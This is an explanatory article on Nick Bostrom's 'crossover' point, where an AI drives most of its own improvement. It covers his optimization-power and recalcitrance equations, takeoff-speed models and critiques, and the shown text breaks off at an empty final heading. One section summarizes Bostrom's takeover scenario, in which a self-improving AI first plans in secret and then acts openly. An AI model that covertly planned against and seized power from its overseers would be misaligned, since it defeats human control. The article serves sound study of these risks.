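# Bostrom's crossover point: when an AI system drives most of its own improvement

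## Bostrom's definition of the crossover

The crossover is a hypothetical stage in the development of artificial intelligence: the point beyond which an AI system improves mainly through its own work and no longer through the work that people do on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the stage this name. The book is about how people might come to build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and whether they could keep control of them. Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, spends only a few pages on the crossover, most of them in chapter 4. (Page numbers are those of the 2014 Oxford University Press hardback; the paperback has different ones.)

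The idea behind the crossover goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom quotes the passage on page 4. His crossover requires only that the system do most of the work of improving itself, which could happen long before it surpassed everyone at everything, as Good's machine does.

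### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom begins Chapter 4 by asking how long it would take to get from a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. He separates this from the question of when the human-level machine will arrive, since a person could think that machine is a century away and still expect superintelligence within a week of its arrival.

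Bostrom's Figure 7 plots the capability of the most advanced machine against time. The lowest level marked is the human baseline, which is what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. Bostrom fixes this baseline at about its 2014 level so that later improvements in people's tools do not raise it. The takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline. The next level is the civilization baseline, the combined intellectual capability of all present-day humanity. The takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, which is vastly above the civilization baseline, though the machine may continue to improve afterwards.

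In the figure, the crossover sits between the human baseline and the civilization baseline. Bostrom is more careful on page 63, where he writes that a system "may" pass it at some time during the takeoff. He defines it there as a point after which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by others' work on it. Unlike the other landmarks, it has no fixed height. Bostrom calls it a "variable level" on page 74 because how capable a machine must be to outdo its helpers depends on how many helpers it has and how good they are.

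The steepness of the curve determines the kind of takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to negotiate treaties and for universities to train new experts. A moderate one lasts months or years, which leaves time to apply existing institutions to the problem but hardly to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and the outcome then depends on precautions that people took beforehand. These ranges are rough illustrations and leave a gap for takeoffs lasting weeks. Bostrom grants that nothing so large has ever happened so quickly. The Industrial Revolution, one of the nearest parallels, took decades to centuries. He still argues on page 65 that a slow takeoff is improbable. On page 77 he is slightly less firm, writing that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely but that a slow one "cannot be excluded".

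### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The argument for that verdict rests on two quantities. Optimization power is Bostrom's term for the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. An hour of a first-rate researcher's thinking counts for more than an hour of a beginner's, and effort on anything other than improving the system counts for nothing. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, or more exactly the inverse of its response to a given amount of optimization power. On page 65 Bostrom combines them:

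$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Twice the effort at the same recalcitrance makes the system improve twice as fast. If recalcitrance doubles too, the extra effort gains nothing.

Bostrom gives human organizations as an example of high recalcitrance. People put a vast amount of work into making firms, governments and networks more efficient, yet he estimates that humanity's total capacity rises by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Improving people's minds through nutrition once had low recalcitrance but now has high recalcitrance, at least outside the poorest countries, because severe deficiencies have mostly disappeared.

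Recalcitrance can change. People usually make the easiest improvements first, which leaves the harder ones for later, but an improvement can also make the next ones easier. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, Benthall (2017) states that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance could rise with intelligence. This is incorrect, because Bostrom raises diminishing returns on page 66 and allows for moderately increasing recalcitrance on page 73.

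On pages 69 and 70, Bostrom describes a stranger case, in which an AI has one part that holds specialized techniques and another capable of general reasoning, and performs only as well as the better part. While the general part is weaker, improving it makes no visible difference, so the AI as a whole looks very hard to improve. Once the general part overtakes the specialized one, every further gain in it improves the AI's performance. Recalcitrance then drops sharply, even though the engineers are working no harder than before.

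The equation says very little by itself. Bostrom calls it "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance. Benthall also points out that Bostrom provides no units for any of the three, but still finds the model useful for spelling out intuitions. Bostrom notes that anyone who knew how much effort was going into a system, and how fast the system was improving as a result, could calculate its recalcitrance. But recalcitrance is then just whatever number makes the equation correct, so *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, labels the equation "true by definition". It therefore cannot be evidence for or against a fast takeoff. The substantive claims are about how optimization power and recalcitrance will behave around the human level, and the crossover is part of the claims about optimization power.

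### The inequality

In Box 4, which starts on page 75, Bostrom divides the optimization power acting on a system by where it comes from:

$$O = O_{\text{system}} + O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

$O_{\text{system}}$ is the design effort that the system applies to itself. $O_{\text{project}}$ comes from the project that is building it, chiefly its programmers and engineers. $O_{\text{world}}$ is whatever effort from everyone else ends up improving this system, such as better chips from the semiconductor industry or new results in computer science. The system reaches the crossover when

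$$O_{\text{system}} > O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

and Bostrom adds in brackets that this must hold "across all significant dimensions of improvement".

If we set aside the brackets for now, the condition is that the system supplies more than half of the total optimization power. Suppose that in some month the project's staff contribute 60 units, the outside world 30 and the system 40. (The units are invented, since nobody has real ones.) The system contributes more than the outside world, but it is short of the crossover because the staff and the outside world together contribute 90. If the system later contributes 100 units while everyone else's effort stays the same, it has passed the crossover, with about 53 percent of a total of 190.

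Bostrom expects a system that reaches the human baseline to attract investment and researchers, which raises $O_{\text{project}}$, and $O_{\text{world}}$ may rise as well if the results are public. If the staff's contribution rose to 100 units and the world's to 50, the system would have to contribute more than 150 to pass the crossover. Excitement about a promising system thus speeds its progress but also raises the contribution it needs to reach the crossover. Benthall writes total optimization power as $\alpha I + \beta$, where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $\alpha$ is the rate at which that intelligence turns into work on improving the system, and $\beta$ is all the effort from outside. The crossover then comes at $I = \beta/\alpha$, which is higher when there is more outside effort or when the system puts less of its ability into improving itself.

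The condition in brackets can change whether a system has reached the crossover. If 90 of the system's 100 units go to software and 10 to chips, while 20 of the outsiders' 90 go to software and 70 to chips, the system leads by 100 to 90 in total but is far behind on chips. Chips are surely a significant dimension, so on the natural reading of Bostrom's phrase this is not yet the crossover. He does not list the dimensions or explain how large one must be to count. Elsewhere in the chapter he distinguishes improvements to a system's algorithms, content (roughly, what it knows) and hardware, which is a reasonable list to start from. He also assumes that such different kinds of work can be measured on a single scale and added together.

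The verbal definition on page 63 has no condition about dimensions, and it concerns the source of the improvement, whereas the inequality concerns the source of the effort. A system can supply most of the effort without producing most of the improvement. For example, if software has become hard to improve while chips are still easy to improve, the outsiders' 70 units of work on chips may account for most of the progress. Bostrom's argument about growth depends on the effort that a more capable system puts into improving itself, so the inequality is the version to use.

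### What counts as the system's own work

Bostrom qualifies this in his notes (pages 273 and 274), where he says that a system may not reach the crossover at a sharply defined point. It may gradually come to outperform the outside research team on more and more of the tasks involved in improving it. For example, it might pass the team at debugging one year and at designing experiments the next, so picking a single date for the crossover would be rather arbitrary.

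In another note, Bostrom says that $O_{\text{world}}$ covers only the part of the world's effort that goes into improving the system in question. It is close to zero for a project that works in complete isolation, even though the project started with computers, scientific concepts and educated staff that it owes to centuries of other people's work. The inequality compares only current effort. In the example above, an isolated project would reach the crossover once the system contributed more than 60 units, while a connected one would need more than 90. But the isolated project also loses 30 units of help, so it may take longer to reach its lower threshold.

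Bostrom defines "the system" broadly. If two AIs are good at improving each other, he suggests treating both as parts of a larger system. On page 74 he adds that designing a successor amounts to self-improvement. A model that writes better training code for the next model is therefore improving itself in Bostrom's sense, even if its own code and parameters never change.

Bostrom does not count people's work as part of the system's own contribution, which is easy to overlook. *Superintelligence 6* rewords the crossover as the point at which the inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs, and uses Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their time at work searching, they save 0.05 percent of their working time. The company's next improvement then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, which is a very weak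 feedback loop. If Google's products also organized its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, a 10 percent improvement in everything might make the staff nearly 10 percent more productive, and Google would then have reached the crossover by this definition. The example illustrates the feedback well, but the employees are still doing the work, and Bostrom would count their effort under $O_{\text{project}}$. A company could therefore meet the reworded definition while its software fell far short of the inequality.

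### Human level, full automation and superintelligence

A machine can reach the human baseline without reaching the crossover, because a single system as able as one ordinary adult adds little to a project with five hundred engineers. In principle, a system could also reach the crossover first. Bostrom uses the term "seed AI" for an initially limited AI that can improve its own design, and on page 29 he allows that one might be below human level in most respects yet have a special talent for coding and AI research. It could outdo its programmers at improving itself while being unable to do most human jobs. Figure 7 shows the human baseline before the crossover, but the inequality doesn't require that order. The crossover also depends on what the system works on, since a brilliant machine that only answers customers' questions contributes nothing to $O_{\text{system}}$.

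Full automation is a stricter condition than the crossover. It requires that people contribute no design effort, whereas at the crossover they may still contribute a great deal, as long as the system contributes more. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the AI company Anthropic, reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Bostrom uses the phrase more loosely, for a process in which each version of an AI designs a better version, which is then better at designing the next. Anthropic also describes a future in which AI development is "substantially automated" while humans still set research directions and judge results. Whether that future is past the crossover depends on how much the choice of direction is worth. Bostrom weights optimization power by quality, so a few people deciding what to work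 on could in principle outweigh a vast amount of automated coding.

The crossover also differs from superintelligence, which Bostrom tentatively defines on page 22 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The crossover involves only the work of improving the system, and the comparison is only with the people whose effort reaches it. If those people are three programmers in an isolated project, the system can reach the crossover with relatively little capability. It makes sense for Figure 7 to place the crossover below the civilization baseline because the people improving any one system are a small part of humanity. A machine with the capability of all humanity would easily outdo them if it worked on the same task.

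### The crossover in the takeover scenario

The crossover appears once more in chapter 6, on pages 95 and 96, where Bostrom imagines how an AI might seize power. In the "pre-criticality phase", scientists build a seed AI. It relies on human programmers for most of the "heavy lifting" at first and takes over more of the work as it grows more capable. At some point it becomes better at AI design than the programmers are. From then on, when the AI improves itself, "it improves the thing that does the improving". By the end of this recursive self-improvement phase, the system is strongly superintelligent. The rest of the story, in which the AI first plans in secret and then acts openly, does not involve the crossover.

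The dividing line in this story is whether the AI is better at AI design than the programmers, which depends on skill alone, while the inequality in Box 4 also depends on the quantity of work. A system slightly worse than every programmer could contribute more than all of them together by running as thousands of copies. A more skilled system might contribute less than the programmers if it had little computing power.

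In a parenthetical remark, Bostrom says that we can think of the recursive self-improvement phase as the part of the takeoff just after the crossover, provided that the AI's capability grows explosively in that period and that its own work on itself causes the growth. He would not need to assume explosive growth if it were part of the definition of "crossover".

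## How the crossover affects the speed of growth

Bostrom expects growth to speed up after the crossover because of feedback. Before the crossover, a gain in the system's capability adds little to the total effort, since most of it comes from people. Afterwards, he writes on page 74, any gain in capability brings a proportional gain in the effort going into the next improvement. In Box 4 (pages 75 to 77), he claims this leads to explosive growth for a fairly wide range of recalcitrance curves and works through two of them.

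### Constant recalcitrance

In the simpler example, recalcitrance is a constant $k$, all the effort comes from the AI, and the AI spends all its intelligence $I$ on improving itself. The growth equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{k}, \qquad I = I_0\,e^{t/k}$$

where $I_0$ is the starting level. This is exponential growth, like money at a fixed interest rate. Capability doubles every $0.69k$ units of time, and going from 100 to 200 takes exactly as long as going from 1 to 2. Bostrom suggests that the doubling time could be mere seconds in some scenarios. Even with a doubling time of one day, the system would improve a thousandfold in ten days. That is a fast takeoff, although the percentage growth rate never rises.

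This example leaves people out, so it cannot tell us what happens as the AI overtakes them. If we put back a constant outside effort $c$, we get

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c + I}{k}$$

and the crossover comes at $I = c$. Percentage growth is $(1 + c/I)/k$, which equals $2/k$ at the crossover and falls towards $1/k$ afterwards. So the AI does more and more of the work while its percentage growth declines, because the outsiders' fixed contribution becomes small relative to the system they are improving.

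### Falling recalcitrance

Bostrom's more dramatic example starts from a trend. People apply a constant effort $c$, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with past improvements in computer hardware and software together. If constant effort produces exponential growth, the system must be getting easier to improve as it improves. Recalcitrance is then $1/I$, and

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{1/I} = cI$$

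At the crossover the AI's own effort equals $c$, so the total is $2c$. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

Let $x$ be capability relative to its level at the crossover. Solving the equation gives the number of months since the crossover:

$$t = 18\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{2x}{1+x}\right)$$

For $x = 2$ this is $18 \times \log_2(4/3)$, or 7.5 months, Bostrom's figure for the next doubling. For $x = 1000$ it is just under 18 months (he gives 17.9). As $x$ grows without limit, the fraction approaches 2 and the time approaches 18 months, so capability becomes infinite at that point. Bostrom does not expect this, since a real system would run into physical limits first.

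Growth accelerates well before the AI does half the work, and the growth rate doesn't jump at the crossover. If we count the AI's contribution from the start, successive doublings take about 13.3, 10.5, 7.5 and 4.7 months, with the crossover between the second and third. Bostrom's doubling time drops suddenly from 18 months to 7.5 only because he ignores the AI's contribution until it equals everyone else's.

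### When acceleration begins

The table applies the same calculation to four shapes of recalcitrance, with outside effort held constant. Each entry is the number of months a doubling takes, scaled so that the doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months in every column.

| Capability relative to the crossover | AI's share of effort | Recalcitrance falls as $1/I$ | Falls as $1/\sqrt{I}$ | Constant | Rises as $I$ |
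|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ to ½ | 20% to 33% | 13.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| ½ to 1 | 33% to 50% | 10.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 67% to 80% | 4.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 18.7 |
| 4 to 8 | 80% to 89% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 42.9 |

The AI's share of the effort changes in the same way in all four columns, but each doubling takes less time than the last in one column and more time in another.

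There is a simple rule behind this. Suppose recalcitrance varies as $I^p$, and let $s$ be the AI's share of the effort. A 1 percent gain in capability then raises total effort by $s$ percent. To keep percentage growth constant, effort would have to rise by $1 + p$ percent, so percentage growth increases only if

$$s > 1 + p$$

In Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance, $p$ is $-1$, and any contribution from the AI is enough for acceleration. With constant recalcitrance, $p$ is 0, and the AI would have to supply more than 100 percent of the effort, which is impossible. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of capability, the required share is exactly one half, so this is the only one of the three cases in which acceleration begins at the crossover.

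The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on how steeply recalcitrance falls. Bostrom gets a steep fall by assuming that constant effort produced the historical trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence against this assumption. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Recalcitrance stayed constant if effort grew as fast as capability, and rose if effort grew faster.

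Bostrom offers his two examples only as illustrations. He concludes that feedback around the crossover tends strongly to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. That holds in every column of the table, since $c + I$ is always more than $c$. But this conclusion is much weaker than the claim that growth will be explosive.

### Benthall's objection

Benthall objects that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence. He lets both quantities increase in a straight line:

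$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

The numerator is optimization power and the denominator is recalcitrance. Once $I$ is large, the constants $\beta_o$ and $\beta_r$ hardly matter, and the rate of improvement settles at $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$. The system then gains the same amount every year, so there is no intelligence explosion, even though the AI does almost all the work. One reason he gives is that searching for improvements gets harder once the easy ones are gone.

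Benthall also argues that prediction, which he takes to be an essential part of intelligence, has inherent limits. A system's calculations cannot be better than perfectly accurate, it cannot run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get better data from the outside world. These limits show that a system cannot improve indefinitely by rewriting its own software, but not that the limit on its improvement is anywhere near human level. A takeoff could be over before the system reached that limit. Benthall himself says that the argument from rising recalcitrance is not decisive.

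Bostrom argues that a takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as effort grew quickly enough. The equation supports this as a claim about speed. If the AI supplies all the effort and recalcitrance rises as $\sqrt{I}$, capability grows as the square of time. That could be very fast if the system were easy enough to improve at the start, although percentage growth would fall throughout. The two authors really disagree about the shape of the recalcitrance curve, which algebra cannot settle.

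### The returns exponent

Recent work usually puts the question in terms of a single equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is the AI's capability, $k$ is now a constant that sets the overall speed, and $r$ is the returns exponent. If the AI supplies all the effort and recalcitrance varies as $I^p$, then $r = 1 - p$. Constant recalcitrance gives $r = 1$, Bostrom's falling recalcitrance gives $r = 2$, and Benthall's rising recalcitrance gives $r = 0$ once the system is very capable.

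Growth is exponential at $r = 1$ and slower than exponential below it. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which comes sooner the larger the exponent is. At $r = 2$, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take only twice as long as the first. At $r = 1.1$, each takes 93 percent as long as the last, and the total is about 15 times the first, or about 30 years if the first doubling took two.

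The condition $r > 1$ means that doubling capability more than doubles the speed of improvement. It describes the rate of return, not the AI's share of the work. In this version of the equation the AI already does all the work, and growth still slows if $r$ is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about I. J. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. It may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something else slows the loop.

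They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They chose it partly because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some apply that phrase to any feedback at all, and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth or to fully autonomous improvement, according to a note by two of the paper's authors published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems.

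Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate whether the condition currently holds. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by around 9 percent since coding agents launched, though they think this figure has been increasing. The threshold is again a rate of return, and it could be met or missed whether people do most of the research or very little of it.

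### Generation time

The equation for $A$ treats improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, a developer has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help develop its successor. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time" and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

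If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose the gain in each round is the square of current capability. The continuous equation with $r = 2$ would reach infinity in a finite time, but with rounds of equal length the growth is doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but finite.

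Ord proves that growth towards a vertical asymptote requires two things:

$$\sum_{n} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

where $T_n$ is the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is the gain in capability from it. If the rounds last 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length is infinite and there is no asymptote. Enormous gains per round cannot make up for this. By contrast, if generation times shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount each time is sufficient.

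This casts doubt on Bostrom's falling-recalcitrance example. Once the system in that example is about 12 times as capable as it was at the crossover, its next doubling takes less than a month. The doubling that brings it to a thousand times its crossover capability takes about 19 hours. If training a new version still takes months, the continuous equation will have stopped describing the system long before then. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, points out that bigger improvements don't automatically make the rounds shorter.

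Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while the rounds were getting shorter, then exponential at a much higher rate, and finally level off. The process would not be safe even without an asymptote, because AI research running ten times as fast as before would fit a decade of progress into a year. His requirement is about how long each round takes, and is separate from the AI's share of the work and the size of the return. He uses the term "recursive self-improvement" even for loops in which people do nearly all the work.

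### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a quantity much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The gain $a$ is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. A fraction $\chi$ of that gain survives evaluation, training and deployment and reaches the next system. The hardening rate $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds when $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is above 1, but its effect dies away when $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is below 1.

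This threshold is also a rate of return. Burtsev notes that $\chi$ can be high even when people remain heavily involved, as long as useful results from AI get through the process efficiently. A highly autonomous system can have a low $\chi$ if its results fail evaluation. In his basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress but leaves $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ unchanged, so fast progress alone is poor evidence that the process is amplifying itself.

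Bostrom's equation fits this framework. With constant outside effort, the realized gain $\chi a$ is the AI's share of the effort $s$, and the hardening rate is $1 + p$. The reproduction number is therefore $s/(1+p)$, which gives the same condition as before. The return thus depends on the hardening rate as well as the AI's share of the work. At the crossover $s$ is one half, so with constant recalcitrance the reproduction number is only 0.5.

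Crossing the threshold may also matter less than it sounds. If $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is 2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, the amplified effect cannot double more than once every six months, however many researchers are at work. The amplification may also end as easy discoveries run out. Feedback can still be important below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's simulations, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is always below 1, yet feedback shortens the time to superintelligence from about 96 years to 74. He chose the values to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts.

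### Efficiency and capability

All of these equations treat AI research ability as a single number, which implies that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to avoid this by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the human staff and the stock of computers stayed fixed.

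The crossover can speed up growth only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold up research. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the amount of AI labor doesn't grow.

Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the reasoning behind such comparisons: if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the inputs that produced it, the returns to research may be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of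 finding new ideas.

The capability return compares the growth of research inputs with how fast the human-only share of tasks is shrinking, after adjusting for how much the remaining human tasks delay the rest. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. He calculates that each doubling of this length automates about 60 percent of the work that was still human-only. His estimate of the return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

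Both central estimates meet their conditions, but the uncertainty is large. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, and both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

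In the model, capability is the share of tasks that AI does, but whether AI has crossed the threshold depends on how quickly the share left to humans shrinks. An AI that does 90 percent of the tasks may therefore be on either side of the threshold, and an explosion is possible even though AI never does 100 percent of them.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues do calculate a threshold as a share of tasks. They model the whole economy, where higher output also pays for more research and more computers, and find that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. This is far below the half that Bostrom's crossover requires, but they can state the threshold as a share only because they have already fixed the returns to research and the share of income that goes to workers. They also assume that slow human tasks never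 become a bottleneck, which they do not believe is true of the real economy. Once they allow for bottlenecks, explosive growth depends on how fast new tasks are automated.

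## Whether an AI project would reach the crossover and then take off quickly

The growth equations describe what happens as an AI supplies more and more of the effort, but not whether it ever will. On pages 66 to 77, Bostrom argues that it will, though any step in his argument could fail. Outside effort rises once a system looks promising, and recalcitrance is probably low near the human baseline, so the system improves quickly. It then becomes able to supply most of the effort itself, and feedback speeds up the rest of the takeoff.

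The first is the easiest to accept. Bostrom expects money and researchers to flow in once a system reaches the human baseline, but both began flowing in before then. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the leading AI companies are already spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined.

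More funding doesn't always bring more progress, though. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace looked at renewable energy, which she chose before seeing the figures. Government funding rose steeply in the early 1980s, but the measures of progress she found barely responded. She notes that this is only one example.

### Overhangs and the missing insight

Bostrom gives three main reasons why a system might become easy to improve at about the human level. One is that a key insight might come late. If programmers have everything ready except one idea, finding it could take the AI from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

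The other two are overhangs, which are existing resources that a new system could quickly exploit. The content overhang is what people have written. On page 71 Bostrom imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads as fast as TextRunner, a University of Washington program that worked with 500 million web pages. Such a system would master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. The hardware overhang is existing computers. If the first human-level software runs on a PC, a million dollars would buy enough machines to scale it up by a factor of thousands, and custom chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred. Bostrom also mentions an algorithm overhang, a stock of ready-made design improvements, but thinks it less likely.

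All of this assumes that nobody has already used the stock. In the discussion under her guide, Grace asks why a machine that reads so fast would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Similarly, if more hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will probably already be using a lot of it. Each overhang is also a one-off gain. According to another comment there, a late insight could transform any technology but rarely does so on a large scale.

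Grace was right about content. Language models improved by training on much of the internet while they were still far below people at most tasks. Chan and colleagues now describe this text as scarce, and they expect that after 2028 there won't be enough new text to keep AI improving even at its present pace. In mathematics and coding, developers get around the shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. It is unclear how well this would work in a field like biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and costly experiment.

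The hardware overhang is harder to dismiss. Bostrom warns on page 77 that the first human-level machine might need expensive supercomputers, so that nobody could cheaply run a thousand times as many, and this is roughly how things have turned out. But training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer can run a great many copies once training is finished. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present computers could support an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that the AI matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems. If both assumptions hold, AI could go from matching one researcher to vastly outnumbering the staff as soon as the developer turned its computers over to the task.

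### The distance to the crossover

Grace rebuilt Bostrom's argument in ten steps, adding assumptions that it seems to need but the chapter does not state. She considers the fifth step the most controversial: either rapid improvement before the crossover is already explosive, or the crossover is close. Without this step, a human-level system might not reach the crossover within "minutes to years", as the later steps require. The argument also requires that recalcitrance not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Grace doesn't think the argument holds, though she invites readers to tell her if she has presented it unfairly.

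Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance shows how much depends on the fifth step. Suppose that a system at the human baseline does the work of one researcher, and that a thousand people are improving it and would double its capability every 18 months without its help. By the formula in the previous section, the system takes about 13.5 years to reach the crossover, and then less than 18 months to reach any level, however high. This 15-year takeoff is much nearer to Bostrom's slow category than to his fast one, even though growth is explosive in the last year and a half. With ten people and the same doubling time, the system reaches the crossover in 3.7 years.

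If the developer can run a thousand copies on the first day, and their contributions add together, the 13.5 years are no longer needed. The fifth step therefore depends largely on the hardware overhang.

Grace complains that Bostrom never says in the chapter how much the effort will grow or where the crossover lies. She argues that at least one of the two would have to be unusual, because people often become interested in promising technologies without those technologies taking over their own development. Bostrom comes closest to giving a figure in the next chapter, on page 82, where he supposes that a project takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. He chose these numbers to show how a six-month lead over a rival could become decisive, and he gives no reason to expect them.

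She also compares two imaginary projects, one that supplies all its own inputs and one that gets most of them from the world. Both start at a tenth of the world's size and with the same growth rate. The self-reliant project is past the crossover from the start, while the other reaches it only when it has grown as large as the world. If recalcitrance falls as in Bostrom's example and both projects start out growing 10 percent a year, the self-reliant one goes to infinity after 10 years. The other reaches the crossover after about 19 years and goes to infinity after 26.

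The project with help is slower because it is eleven times as hard to improve. We can infer this because it starts with eleven times as much effort behind it and still grows no faster. We therefore can't tell much about how close a project is to an explosion from its growth rate unless we also know who is doing the work.

### One project against the world

Most real projects resemble the one that gets help, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued for years. He doubts that a single project could quickly match what the rest of the world can do. In 2008 he described an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them further, and continue until it can more or less take over the world. *Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 2008) compares this plan with the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer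 tools. Engelbart ran a skilled team on that plan, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and email. Although these inventions were extraordinary, other people adopted and developed them, and Engelbart's team never pulled away from everyone else.

This kind of feedback can be very weak. In Grace's Google example, a 10 percent faster search saved the staff only 0.05 percent of their working time. At Bostrom's crossover, a 10 percent gain in the system's capability would raise the total effort by 5 percent, a hundred times as much.

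Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written about self-improving machines since the early 2000s, debated all this with Hanson in 2008. In his reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", included in the book of their debate, he argues that better tools helped Engelbart's engineers, but the engineers still had to do the thinking. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggests a way to tell whether computers or their engineers are driving the improvement. He imagines that engineers at the chip company Intel could use only computers from 1998. If their progress fell to about its 1998 pace, the computers would be driving their own improvement. If it slowed only a little, the engineers would be. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know which would happen.

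Bostrom has a partial answer to Hanson in Box 4. The system only has to outproduce the part of the world's effort that goes into improving it, and most researchers are working on something else. A project can also gather much of the relevant talent in one place, as the Manhattan Project did when it brought a large share of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos. This shows that one project can outweigh everyone outside it. However, the researchers a project gathers count under $O_{\text{project}}$, and the AI has to outdo them as well. Gathering the best people therefore makes the crossover harder to reach, at least until they build a system that can do their work.

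That last possibility distinguishes AI from Engelbart's mouse. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. AI may differ because it can take over research tasks from people, so each advance speeds up a growing share of the work. Hanson's examples are good evidence about tools that people use, but weaker evidence about a tool that could do the researchers' jobs.

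### Sharp threshold or gradual handover

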